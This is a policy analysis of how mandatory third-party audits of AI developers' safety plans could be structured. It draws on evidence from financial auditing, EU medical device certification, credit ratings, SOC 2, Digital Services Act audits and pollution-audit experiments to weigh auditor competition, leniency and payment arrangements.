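The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on public companies, brokers and dealers. An audit firm therefore cannot cut its inspector's budget by refusing to pay. However, the SEC approves the budget, and set it at $362.1 million for 2026, down 9.4 percent from the previous year (SEC, 2026). SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the fee "functions as a tax".

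In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, warned that building a new inspection programme would take years and require hundreds of experienced inspectors (Radical Compliance's *Strikes on PCAOB, State AI Laws Move Ahead*). In June the Senate Banking Committee left the measure out of its draft (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Escapes GOP Bid to Scrap the Enron-era Agency*, 2025).

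The PCAOB survived under new leadership. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) appointed Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at EY, as chairman. He wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on each firm's quality control system. On 2 November the SEC approved changes to the rule his plan depends on (Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). Britain's FRC is making a similar shift.

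This approach may find the cause of repeated mistakes more efficiently, but a firm with a well-documented system can still do a careless audit. The PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

In November the PCAOB divided its enforcement staff into five units, one of them called the Super Intelligence Unit (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). Despite its name, the unit has no power over safety plan audits, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits the PCAOB to audits of public companies and of brokers and dealers.

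### What would carry over to a dozen AI developers

#### A smaller auditor could do the work

The largest barrier in financial auditing would be much lower for safety plan audits. Even if an AI developer serves customers worldwide, most of the staff and records that a safety plan auditor needs are usually in a few offices. The earlier estimate was based on eight people working for ten weeks, while the smallest of the Big Four had more than 12,000 US staff in 2002. A specialist firm of 40 people could audit several developers a year without a network of foreign offices.

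Reputation, liability and conflicts of interest would matter just as much. To limit the conflicts, developers could keep one potential auditor free of other contracts, as some companies do.

#### Concentration would be normal

Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding the squares of firms' market shares. GAO calculated a score of 2,300 for US public company audits in 2006, when the official guidelines treated anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five AI auditors with equal shares would score 5 × 20² = 2,000, so even a healthy market of that size would look highly concentrated. Counting the eligible bidders for each developer's audit would be more useful than this score.

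The loss of one auditor would also be more disruptive. If four auditors each had three developers and a regulator barred one auditor, three developers would need a replacement at once. If the remaining auditors split those developers equally, each one's workload would rise by a third. Andersen's collapse is a reason to punish the people responsible for bad audits, where possible, without destroying the firm. GAO found that some academics worried such limits on punishment would weaken a firm's incentive to do good work, so the regulator would still need the power to close a firm that tolerates bad audits.

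#### Tenders and shared work would suit the market better than rotation

Regular tenders would cost a developer little and make it compare prices. Compulsory rotation of firms would be harder to justify at first, because each new auditor would have to learn the developer's systems and there might be only two or three other firms to choose from. A milder alternative is to keep the firm but change the lead partner on the audit after five years, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires.

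Shared audits could help newcomers. An evaluation group that examined only the test files could learn how an accounting firm does the rest of the work, then bid to lead the next audit. The two organisations would probably duplicate less work than the firms in a French joint audit, because they would contribute different skills.

#### An overseer could inspect every audit, but at a price

Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They separately propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialty endorsements. The FRC's experience suggests describing those tiers carefully, because clients may treat auditors in the top tier as the only safe choices.

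With a dozen audits a year, inspectors could re-examine four each year and reach every developer within three years, or check all twelve while the method is new, instead of relying on small samples. They should publish their findings without percentages, because an auditor with three clients and one deficient audit would have a deficiency rate of 33 percent, which is almost useless for predicting the quality of its next audit.

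The cost per developer would be high. Suppose the body employed 20 people at $300,000 each, including overheads. Split among 12 developers, its $6 million budget would be $500,000 each, or 39 percent of the $1.28 million audit fee in the worked estimate. The PCAOB can spread its costs over thousands of companies. An AI overseer could charge larger developers more or share inspectors with an existing agency.

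The overseer's independence would also depend on how the law funds it. A compulsory fee on developers would stop the auditors from withholding its funding, but a government that disliked its findings could still cut its budget or replace its leaders. A fee formula written into the law and fixed terms for board members would make this harder. Neither would protect the overseer if the legislature chose to abolish it, as the House voted to do with the PCAOB in 2025.

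## Approved auditors in four other markets

Large companies have few choices of financial auditor even though hundreds of firms hold the necessary approval. In some other markets, approval requirements have restricted the choice more. The European Union made it much harder to become an approved assessor of medical devices, and manufacturers waited years for assessments. US regulators recognised only a handful of credit rating agencies for three decades. But almost any licensed US accounting firm can sign a report on a software company's security, and these reports are cheap. The EU's audits of large online platforms require no accreditation, and they are the closest match to audits of AI safety plans because they partly cover safety measures that the platforms designed themselves.

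### Medical devices: stricter approval and a long queue

In the EU, a manufacturer cannot sell a medium- or high-risk medical device until a *notified body* has assessed it. A notified body is a public or private organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. The manufacturer chooses the body and pays its fee.

Under rules dating from the 1990s, some national authorities supervised notified bodies much more strictly than others. Confidence in the system fell after it emerged that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse had for years filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the material its notified body had approved. In 2017 the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which required every notified body to apply again and meet stricter requirements on staff and procedures. Experts from the European Commission and other countries joined the national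 authority in checking each applicant.

#### How many bodies qualified

The table uses figures from the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' own association. The application and certificate counts are running totals for its members, who made up 16 of 18 approved bodies in 2020 and 41 of 52 in 2025.

| Year | Approved bodies | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Applications per certificate |
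|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 | 9.2 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 | 5.2 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 | 3.9 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 | 3.0 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 | 2.2 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 | 1.9 |

Approval has taken an average of 1,041 days, or almost three years, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). The most recent successful applicant needed 745 days. The two slowest steps involved the applicant and its national authority, not the joint team of experts. Checking on site that the applicant had corrected its faults took a median of 245 days, and the authority took a median of 197 days to decide after receiving the joint team's opinion.

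Of the 51 bodies approved under the new test by October 2025, all but six had already held approval under the old rules. Approved bodies were unevenly spread across countries. Medtech Insight's *New German Notified Body Designated Under EU's MDR* reported that Germany had seven of the first 26.

A manufacturer can't choose from all 52 bodies, because each is approved only for certain types of device. Few cover the most complex ones, such as active implants. To add a type, a body has to repeat the whole approval process, and only three of nine requests to do so had succeeded by the time of the Commission's evaluation. The work is also concentrated. By the end of 2025, two of Team-NB's members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new rules, while 33 had each issued fewer than 300.

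#### Delays and moved deadlines

Devices already on sale needed new certificates too. *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, 2022) reported that, as of November 2022, more than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire by the end of 2024 and unfinished applications outnumbered finished ones by more than four to one. Team-NB's members issued about 1,550 certificates in 2022. At that rate, issuing 17,000 would have taken them roughly 11 years.

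The EU responded in 2023 by letting manufacturers that met certain conditions keep selling devices with old certificates past the May 2024 deadline, until December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones. The extension prevented a sudden shortage, but it also allowed products assessed under the weaker rules to stay on sale, in some cases for more than four extra years.

Certificates remain slow to obtain. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed all the approved bodies in March 2026. Of those that had issued certificates for a manufacturer's quality management system, 62 percent said a new certificate usually took 13 to 18 months. When the certificate also covered a product, 41 percent said it took longer than 18 months.

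Manufacturers caused part of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies said more than half of the applications they received were complete. The European Commission found that manufacturers and notified bodies were responsible for almost equal shares of the time.

The notified bodies had hired many people to deal with the queue, but in 2025 their staff numbers fell for the first time in over ten years. Team-NB's members cut their assessment staff by 8 percent and their subcontractors by 21 percent. The extended deadlines may have contributed by spreading the work over more years. Companies had also reduced demand by dropping products. The consultancy EY found that more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the complex rules, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*.

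Safety plan auditors face a similar risk. A firm that hires ten specialists for audits in Illinois in 2028 would lose money if Congress blocked the Illinois law that year.

#### Fees

Notified bodies charged an average of about €43,000 for a manufacturer's first quality management certificate and €49,000 for its most recent one. The average fee for one common kind of product certificate fell from about €76,000 to €68,000. The shortage therefore seems to have lengthened the queue more than it raised fees, at least after the MDR began. These averages cover only MDR certificates, so they cannot show whether fees jumped when the MDR replaced the old rules.

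In a separate survey, manufacturers put the total cost of their most recent quality management certificate at an average of €883,000, including staff time and clinical data. If the two surveys are comparable, the notified body's fee was only about 6 percent of that total. In section 404 audits, the auditor's share of the cost was almost half.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed compulsory fee discounts for very small and small manufacturers. Team-NB (2026) warned that these would have unintended consequences. Its members have an interest in the matter because they would lose income, but the concern is valid. About 65 percent of the medical device manufacturers they serve are very small or small, so they would have to charge the rest more, cut their own costs or accept lower profits.

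#### Effect on quality

Nobody can yet say whether the new system has made devices safer. There has been no major safety scandal since the rules changed, but most devices on the market came through the old system. Reports of serious incidents rose by over 20 percent between 2022 and 2024, which could mean that devices failed more often or that manufacturers reported failures more reliably.

Some patients may have lost access to devices that manufacturers decided were too expensive to certify. In a 2024 survey by an industry association, only 52 percent of manufacturers intended to move their orphan devices, which treat small groups of patients, to the new system.

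The EU could have avoided much of the delay by approving enough bodies before it made their work compulsory. The European Commission acknowledged in its proposal to revise the rules that the number of approved bodies was "very low" when they took effect. The U.S. House bill could cause the same problem, because its duty to hire an IVO starts a year after the first licence, regardless of how many others have qualified. If other organisations applied only after the first licence was granted, and each then took 745 days to qualify, every very large developer would have to hire the same IVO for the first 380 days of the duty.

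### Credit ratings: official recognition that protected incumbents

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers had to hold against the bonds they owned. To prevent brokers from relying on worthless ratings, it accepted only those from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO). It gave this status to Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Other regulators adopted the term, so many banks and funds had a strong reason to avoid bonds that no NRSRO had rated.

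The SEC did not define "nationally recognized". Its staff decided each case by letter, and mainly considered whether investors already used the agency's ratings widely. A new agency therefore needed customers to gain recognition but struggled to attract them without it. Four more agencies had gained recognition by the early 1990s, but mergers had reduced the total to three again by 2000. The staff recognized DBRS in 2003 and A.M. Best in 2005.

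#### The 2006 reform

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced this process with registration. An agency generally needs three years of experience and statements from ten large investors that use its ratings. The SEC has 90 days to register the agency or start proceedings to refuse it. The Act also forbids the SEC from regulating the content of ratings or the methods behind them.

There were ten registered agencies by 2008 and again in 2024, but Moody's, S&P and Fitch still account for more than 90 percent of outstanding ratings. Investors know these three agencies and can easily compare their grades, and many funds have internal rules that name them. The reform made it easier to enter the market but did not remove the advantages the three had built up during 30 years of protection.

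The economist Lawrence White's *The Credit Rating Industry* (2002) gives Moody's and S&P's list price for rating ordinary corporate bonds as about 3.25 basis points (0.0325 percent) of the amount borrowed, or $97,500 for a $300 million bond. Moody's kept more than half of its revenue as operating profit in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Some of that profit was probably rent from limited competition, though a firm with a good reputation can also earn high profits in an open market.

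#### Fitch's growth and the quality of ratings

From the late 1990s to 2007, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from roughly a tenth to a third. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied what happened to its rivals' ratings in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). They compared industries and years in which Fitch had different market shares. Where Fitch's share was larger:

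- Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings;
- their ratings matched the interest rates that investors demanded less closely;
- their ratings were worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

Becker and Milbourn argue that a rating agency protects its reputation because it expects to profit from it later. Competition reduces those future profits, so the agency has less reason to turn down an easy fee today. A company that pays for its own rating will also prefer a generous agency.

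Fitch had held NRSRO status since 1975, so the study measures the effect of a stronger third competitor, not of the 2006 reform. Kee-Hong Bae and colleagues disputed its findings in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). They argued that Fitch tended to have a larger share in industries that differed in other ways, and found no effect on ratings after accounting for those differences.

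A new competitor can even be stricter than the incumbent. *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (2012), by Neil Doherty and colleagues, examines S&P's entry into the market for rating insurers, which A.M. Best had dominated. S&P required insurers to be financially stronger to receive a similar grade. Strong insurers still paid for its ratings because a good grade from a strict agency set them apart from weaker rivals. An AI developer with an excellent compliance record might choose a demanding auditor for the same reason, but a developer with compliance failures to conceal would not.

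Protection from competition did not guarantee accurate ratings either. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove their references to ratings, which made official recognition less valuable.

### SOC 2: many suppliers and low prices

In a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses how well a service company, such as a provider of online payroll software, protects its customers' data. No general law requires these reports, but software companies buy them because business customers often refuse to sign a contract without one.

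A SOC 2 audit resembles a compliance audit of a safety plan. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, and the company chooses controls to meet them. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to 12 months.

#### Who may sign a report

Only a licensed accounting firm may sign a SOC 2 report, but it needs no separate licence for security work. The United States has tens of thousands of accounting firms, though most do not offer these reports. No official register lists those that do, so their exact number is unknown.

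Another accounting firm must review the signer's work about every three years, but the PCAOB has no power to inspect it.

#### What a report costs

Price guides from compliance software companies typically list auditor's fees of about $10,000 to $50,000 for a small or midsize company. Large companies pay more, especially if they want a famous firm. Even $50,000 is only about 4 percent of the $1.28 million worked estimate for a safety plan audit.

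Standard criteria and automated evidence collection keep the price down. But a very low fee limits how much an auditor can check. At $250 an hour, $10,000 pays for 40 hours. If the company has 80 controls and each sampled item takes half an hour, the auditor can check only one item per control and has no time left to write the report.

#### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a US company that sells software for preparing SOC 2 and other compliance audits. In March 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to have worked for one of its clients alleged on Substack that Delve supplied customers with fabricated evidence, including records of meetings and tests that never took place. The author also alleged that Delve drafted auditors' conclusions in advance and that some audit firms approved the reports with little checking.

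Delve denied the allegations and called the article misleading. It said that it provides an automation platform and does not issue compliance reports, and that independent, licensed auditors are solely responsible for the final reports and opinions. According to Delve, customers can choose their own auditor or one from its network. It also said the allegedly fabricated evidence consisted of templates to help customers document their own procedures, and that other compliance platforms offer such templates too.

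An anonymous author's claims do not prove wrongdoing. But any supplier in this market would be tempted to act this way, because the company buying the report often wants it quickly and cheaply, and its customers may only check that a report exists. An accounting licence does little to protect those customers if nobody inspects the work closely.

To check that safety plan auditors write their own conclusions, a regulator could ask for their working papers, including the date of each conclusion's first draft.

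### Digital Services Act audits: checking measures that platforms designed

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies that run online platforms or search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services contribute to, such as the spread of illegal content, harm to children or threats to elections. The companies design the measures themselves, much as AI developers write their own safety plans.

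The platform must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets these duties and more specific ones, such as letting users appeal when it removes a post.

#### Who may audit, and who won the work

Auditors need no official approval, but they must have technical competence, expertise in risk management and a record of professional ethics. They must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and they may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

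Large accounting firms won much of the work in the first round, with reports published in late 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited Microsoft's Bing and LinkedIn. But FTI Consulting, a consultancy, audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist in assessing AI systems, audited Wikipedia.

Open entry let a small specialist win a contract, but the largest platforms still chose well-known firms. Cautious developers may do the same in Illinois.

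The DSA does not require an audit report to state the auditor's fee, so there is little public information about audit prices. Platforms separately pay the European Commission a yearly fee towards the cost of its supervision, up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income.

#### What the auditors concluded

The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives an overall opinion of positive, positive with comments or negative. Under the Commission's auditing rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Many platforms received negative opinions in the first round, which shows that auditors are willing to report failures by the clients that pay them.

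The rule also makes the overall opinion less informative. A platform that meets 49 of 50 duties gets the same result as one that meets none. Illinois's test of whether a developer "substantially complied" has the opposite weakness, because a favourable opinion could hide a serious failure. Under either system, readers need to see the individual findings.

A platform that receives an audit opinion that is not fully positive has one month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. It must publish this response with the audit report. Illinois could adopt a similar requirement, since a developer that had promised in writing to fix a problem would find it harder to explain the same deviation a year later.

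#### Criticism

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), before the DSA became law, that a few very large platforms would have considerable power over the planned audits' auditors, who would depend on them for work, and could use it to get lenient results. The negative opinions are some evidence against this, but they do not show whether the auditors were strict enough, because an auditor could report several minor failures while accepting a weak assessment of the most serious risks.

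Auditors also had no established way to test whether a platform's recommendation system met the DSA's requirement that measures be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Under the Commission's rules, platforms give the auditor the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance. If the auditor simply accepts those benchmarks, the platform has chosen the standard it is judged by. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about some of the most disputed issues.

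The FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments would face the same lack of standards, but compliance audits of safety plans would largely avoid it.

### How the four markets compare with AI

| Market | Entry rule | Number of suppliers | Price or delay | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices | Approval by a national authority after a joint assessment | 18 in 2020; 52 in 2025 | About €49,000 for a recent quality management certificate; usually more than a year | Too early to judge, because most devices came through the old system |
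| US credit ratings | SEC staff decided case by case; registration since the 2006 reform | 3 in 2000; 10 in 2008 and 2024 | About 0.03 percent of a corporate bond in 2002 | May have fallen as competition grew, but the evidence is disputed |
| SOC 2 reports | Any licensed accounting firm | No official count | About $10,000 to $50,000 for small and midsize companies | Varies, and readers find it hard to judge |
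| DSA audits | Expertise and independence, without official approval | At least five firms in the first round | Fees rarely published | Many negative opinions, but few agreed standards |

*Medical devices.* Notified bodies faced tens of thousands of applications, whereas safety plan auditors may have only a dozen clients, so a few new auditors could clear a queue quickly. A manufacturer needs a certificate before it can sell a device, but an Illinois developer can release a model while it waits for its yearly audit. A shortage of auditors would therefore lead to late reports and possible fines, but it wouldn't keep products off the market. The shortage would matter more if a future law required an auditor's approval before each release.

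*Credit ratings.* Investors can eventually compare ratings with the borrowers that defaulted, so a careless agency may damage its reputation. Catastrophes are too rare to provide the same check on AI auditors. But a rating is a forecast, so an agency has much more room to be generous than a compliance auditor does. Becker and Milbourn's warning therefore applies more strongly to adequacy assessments than to compliance audits.

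*SOC 2 reports.* SOC 2 prices are a poor guide to the cost of a full safety plan audit. Thousands of software companies use similar systems and the same criteria, which lets auditors standardise their work. AI developers are few, make different promises and hold more dangerous secrets. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to be more involved in audits when the information is sensitive, claims are costly to verify and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies help to develop the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check only the auditors.

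*DSA audits.* Users and researchers can see some of a platform's failures, such as illegal posts that stay online, while an AI developer's failures may involve a model that only its staff can use. The European Commission can also investigate a platform directly and fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. A platform therefore has a much stronger reason than an AI developer to want its auditor to find problems before the regulator does.

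## Who chooses and pays the auditor

EU-regulated online platforms choose and pay their own auditors, and many still received negative opinions. Auditors chosen and paid this way elsewhere have been much more lenient. Illinois, SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act all leave this arrangement, known as *auditee pays*, in place for AI developers. A developer with eight qualified auditors to choose from may get a low fee, but can also look for the one least likely to report a problem.

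### How competition can reward leniency

An auditor can be lenient without lying. It can check 20 exemptions instead of 59, accept a list that the developer's staff prepared, or decide that "promptly" means within a month. In Illinois, the auditor also judges which deviations are material. The developer can learn much of this before hiring an auditor by asking each bidder how many hours it plans to work and how it would interpret the vaguest commitments.

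Suppose an auditor finds a serious deviation. If it reports the deviation, the developer may hire someone else next year. If it stays silent, it may lose much more, but only if somebody finds out. Silence pays when

extra chance of losing the client × value of the client > chance of discovery × loss if discovered.

Suppose the auditor has three clients, earns a margin of $300,000 a year from each and expects to keep them for five more years. Ignoring interest, each client is worth $1.5 million. If reporting the deviation raises the chance of losing this client by 40 percentage points, the expected cost of reporting is $600,000. If the auditor stays silent and someone finds out, it loses all three clients and pays $1.5 million in legal costs, for a total of $6 million. With a 5 percent chance of discovery, the expected cost of silence is $300,000, half the cost of reporting. Reporting costs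 less than silence only when the chance of discovery is above 10 percent.

Many auditors would report the deviation anyway, but they would tend to lose clients to those that would not.

More competition changes both what an auditor gains by staying silent and what it loses if discovered. Suppose new rivals halve the auditor's margin and make it easier to replace, so that reporting now adds 60 points to the chance of losing the client. Silence then saves an expected $450,000, and discovery would cost $3.75 million, so the chance of discovery would have to exceed 12 percent for reporting to be more profitable. If reporting added only 45 points to the chance of losing the client, that threshold would be 9 percent. Competition can therefore make leniency more or less tempting, depending on how easily clients can switch and how far margins fall.

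### Emissions tests: more rivals, more passes

In New York State, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

The researchers did not place competitors at random, so other differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of the higher pass rate. But garages lost customers after failing their cars, which supports the researchers' explanation that drivers reward leniency and competition makes it harder for a garage to refuse it.

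Bennett and colleagues expect this problem to be worst where rules restrict price competition, because a garage that cannot offer discounts can still attract drivers with lenient tests. AI auditors can compete on price, and a developer cannot switch auditors as easily as a driver can switch garages, because a new auditor has to learn the developer's systems. But an auditor may depend on one developer for a third of its income, while a garage loses little when one driver leaves.

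### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must buy a yearly environmental audit. The state's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its pollution and send a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had several safeguards that lawmakers might consider for AI. Audit teams needed specified scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

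The plants studied in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. The plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. For most plants, this was less than a proper audit would cost, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

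#### The experiment

The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half the plants, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things together:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
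- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20 percent chance of a recheck, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the rechecks.

Under the existing system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than implausibly clean ones. The new system reduced the share of false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

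The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

#### What it means for AI audits

The experiment gives strong evidence that the whole package worked, but it cannot show how much each part contributed. Other data suggest that the accuracy payments helped independently, so a government that copied only the central pool could not expect the same results. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to other industries.

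A safety plan audit would be easier to recheck than a factory emissions audit in one respect, because a second auditor can read the same approval email months later, while emissions change from day to day. But if the developer hides an internal model from the first auditor, the second may miss it too.

The Gujarat regulator also often punished violations when it had evidence of them, so the plants had a reason to care about accurate reports. Illinois's low penalties give a large AI developer less reason to change its behaviour.

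### What the payment clauses leave open

All the current texts let the developer pay its auditor.

| Text | Payment | Financial ties | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Allowed, but not tied to results | Neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Same as Illinois | Same as Illinois | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Left to regulations | Regulations must ensure "adequate independence" from the AI industry | Developer, from the licensed IVOs |
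| California SB 813 | "Reasonable market rates", not tied to results | State agency considers how the IVO manages conflicts | Developer, if it wants an audit |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, a developer "shall not condition any payment" on the audit's results. This rules out a bonus for a clean opinion, but the developer can still give next year's audit to another auditor. The auditor in the example above expected to lose $600,000 by being honest, even though no bonus was at stake.

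The final text of SB 813, on GovBuddy, lets an IVO charge "reasonable market rates". California's agency could use this wording to object to a suspiciously high fee. But the market rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for a proper audit. If lenient auditors set a similarly low rate in California, the agency will have to decide whether it is reasonable.

Illinois and the House bill ban financial interests in the client, which would stop an auditor from owning the client's shares but does not limit how much of the auditor's income may come from one developer. SB 813 requires IVOs to report each year any relevant changes in their funding, which may reveal dependence on one developer but does not prevent it.

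The Illinois audit clause also has no rules on how a developer must choose its auditor, how long it must keep the auditor or what it must disclose when it hires a new one. The Act requires the auditor to "produce a report", but does not cover what happens if the developer dismisses the auditor first. The developer's duty to publish begins when it receives the report. If a developer saw a critical draft, ended the contract and hired a second auditor, the public might see only the second auditor's report.

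Closing this gap would cost little. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. US public companies must already tell the SEC when they change auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. An AI law could require the same, and could make each appointment last three years unless a regulator agreed to end it early. If these rules cut the extra chance of losing the client from 40 percentage points to 15, the auditor in the example would save only $225,000 by staying silent, less than its expected loss of $300,000 from discovery.

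### Alternatives to auditee pays

Fathom supports private auditors, but its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary verification "more naturally" than mandatory verification. The table compares seven ways to change the auditor's incentives.

| Alternative | Independence from the developer | Cost | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | High | Higher fees, because nobody selects the cheapest auditor | Ends bidding but gives newcomers work |
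| Pooled levy | Low if developers still choose | Some administration | Small |
| Fixed fees | Low if developers still choose | Depends on the fee | Ends price competition |
| Government auditors | High, but politicians may interfere | Salaries and training | May displace private firms |
| Rechecks | Fairly high | About 5 percent of the fee in the example below | Small, if enough auditors are free |
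| Auditor liability | Moderate | Higher insurance premiums | Hardest on small auditors |
| Compulsory insurance | Depends on the insurer | Potentially large premiums | New buyers of audits, but a burden on small developers |

#### Random assignment

If a regulator assigns auditors at random, an auditor cannot improve its chances of being assigned to a developer again by pleasing it. The auditor might still hope for consulting work from the developer, so the law would need to forbid such work for some time after the audit. Random assignment would also help new audit firms, since they would not need an established reputation to get their first client.

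A random draw could assign an auditor with no biology expertise to a developer whose plan depends on biological tests. The regulator should therefore draw only from auditors with the right skills and no conflict of interest, which may leave two or three candidates.

Random assignment also gives up the savings from bidding. In the earlier bidding example, auditors' costs ranged from $1 million to $3 million, and the expected fee with five bidders was $1.67 million. An auditor drawn at random would have costs of $2 million on average. If the regulator set the fee at $2 million, half the auditors would lose money. At $2.5 million, three-quarters could cover their costs, but the developer would pay about $830,000 more than under competitive bidding.

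For a market of about a dozen developers, it would be better for an agency to choose auditors by tender. Auditors would bid on price and quality, and the developer would pay the winner. Auditors would still compete on price, but the developer could no longer reward leniency. The agency might simply accept the lowest bid, so it should set a minimum amount of work first. The developer could have the right to reject a bidder for a stated reason, such as a past leak. Lawmakers would have to change the Illinois and House texts to allow this, because both require the developer to retain the auditor.

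#### A pooled levy

Developers could pay into a fund that pays the auditors. But if each developer kept choosing its own auditor, the auditor would still lose income when the developer replaced it.

The fund should charge each developer for its own audit rather than split the total equally. If 12 developers shared all audit costs equally and one kept such poor records that its audit cost an extra $1.2 million, that developer would pay only $100,000 of the extra, and the other 11 would pay the rest.

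A fund would be more useful if it paid auditors for accuracy. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) presents a theoretical model in which a government subsidises auditors but cannot tell good ones from bad. Paying every auditor the same amount did not help, because careless auditors received it too. Paying mainly for violations found could also fail. If developers behaved well whenever they faced a skilled auditor, that auditor would find too few violations to recover the cost of its skills.

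Results in the model were better when the government paid every auditor except those it caught missing something they should have found. A fund could copy this by holding back 20 percent of a $1.28 million fee, or $256,000, for a year, and keeping the money if a recheck found a serious omission. The government would need to be good at finding omissions. The benefits were weaker when the model had only about ten AI companies, which is close to the real number.

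#### Fixed fees

A fixed fee stops a developer from hiring whichever auditor offers the fewest hours at the lowest price. But if the developer can still choose its auditor, auditors can compete only on quality and leniency, and evidence from emissions testing suggests that some clients prefer leniency. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by combining the fixed fee with random assignment of auditors.

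An auditor on a fixed fee also earns more by doing less work. The regulator would have to specify minimum samples and update the fee as developers released more models. It could set the fee so low that good auditors leave the market, or so high that auditors are paid more than they need to stay in it.

#### Government auditors

A government auditor has no client to lose, but its budget and leaders depend on politicians who may want a developer to succeed. Public inspectors don't necessarily do better than private auditors. In Gujarat, courts turned to private auditors after public inspections disappointed them. In the model by Bova et al., private auditors with the right incentives balanced safety against unnecessary delay better than direct government regulation did. That result depends on several assumptions, including that the government can monitor the market well.

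Government staff may be most useful for checking private auditors' work, because this takes fewer people than doing every audit.

#### Rechecks by a second auditor

Suppose a second auditor repeats a quarter of the work in one audit out of five, chosen at random. Each recheck of a $1.28 million audit would cost $320,000, or an average of $64,000 per audit, which is 5 percent of the fee. If each recheck had an 80 percent chance of exposing a serious omission, the policy would raise the overall chance of discovery to at least 16 percent. The auditor in the first example would then face an expected loss of at least $960,000 for staying silent, compared with $600,000 for being honest.

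This is probably the best value of the seven options, and it would work even if developers still chose their auditors. With 12 developers, it would mean two or three rechecks a year. The first auditor must not know in advance which audits the regulator will select, as the PCAOB learned when KPMG obtained its inspection lists.

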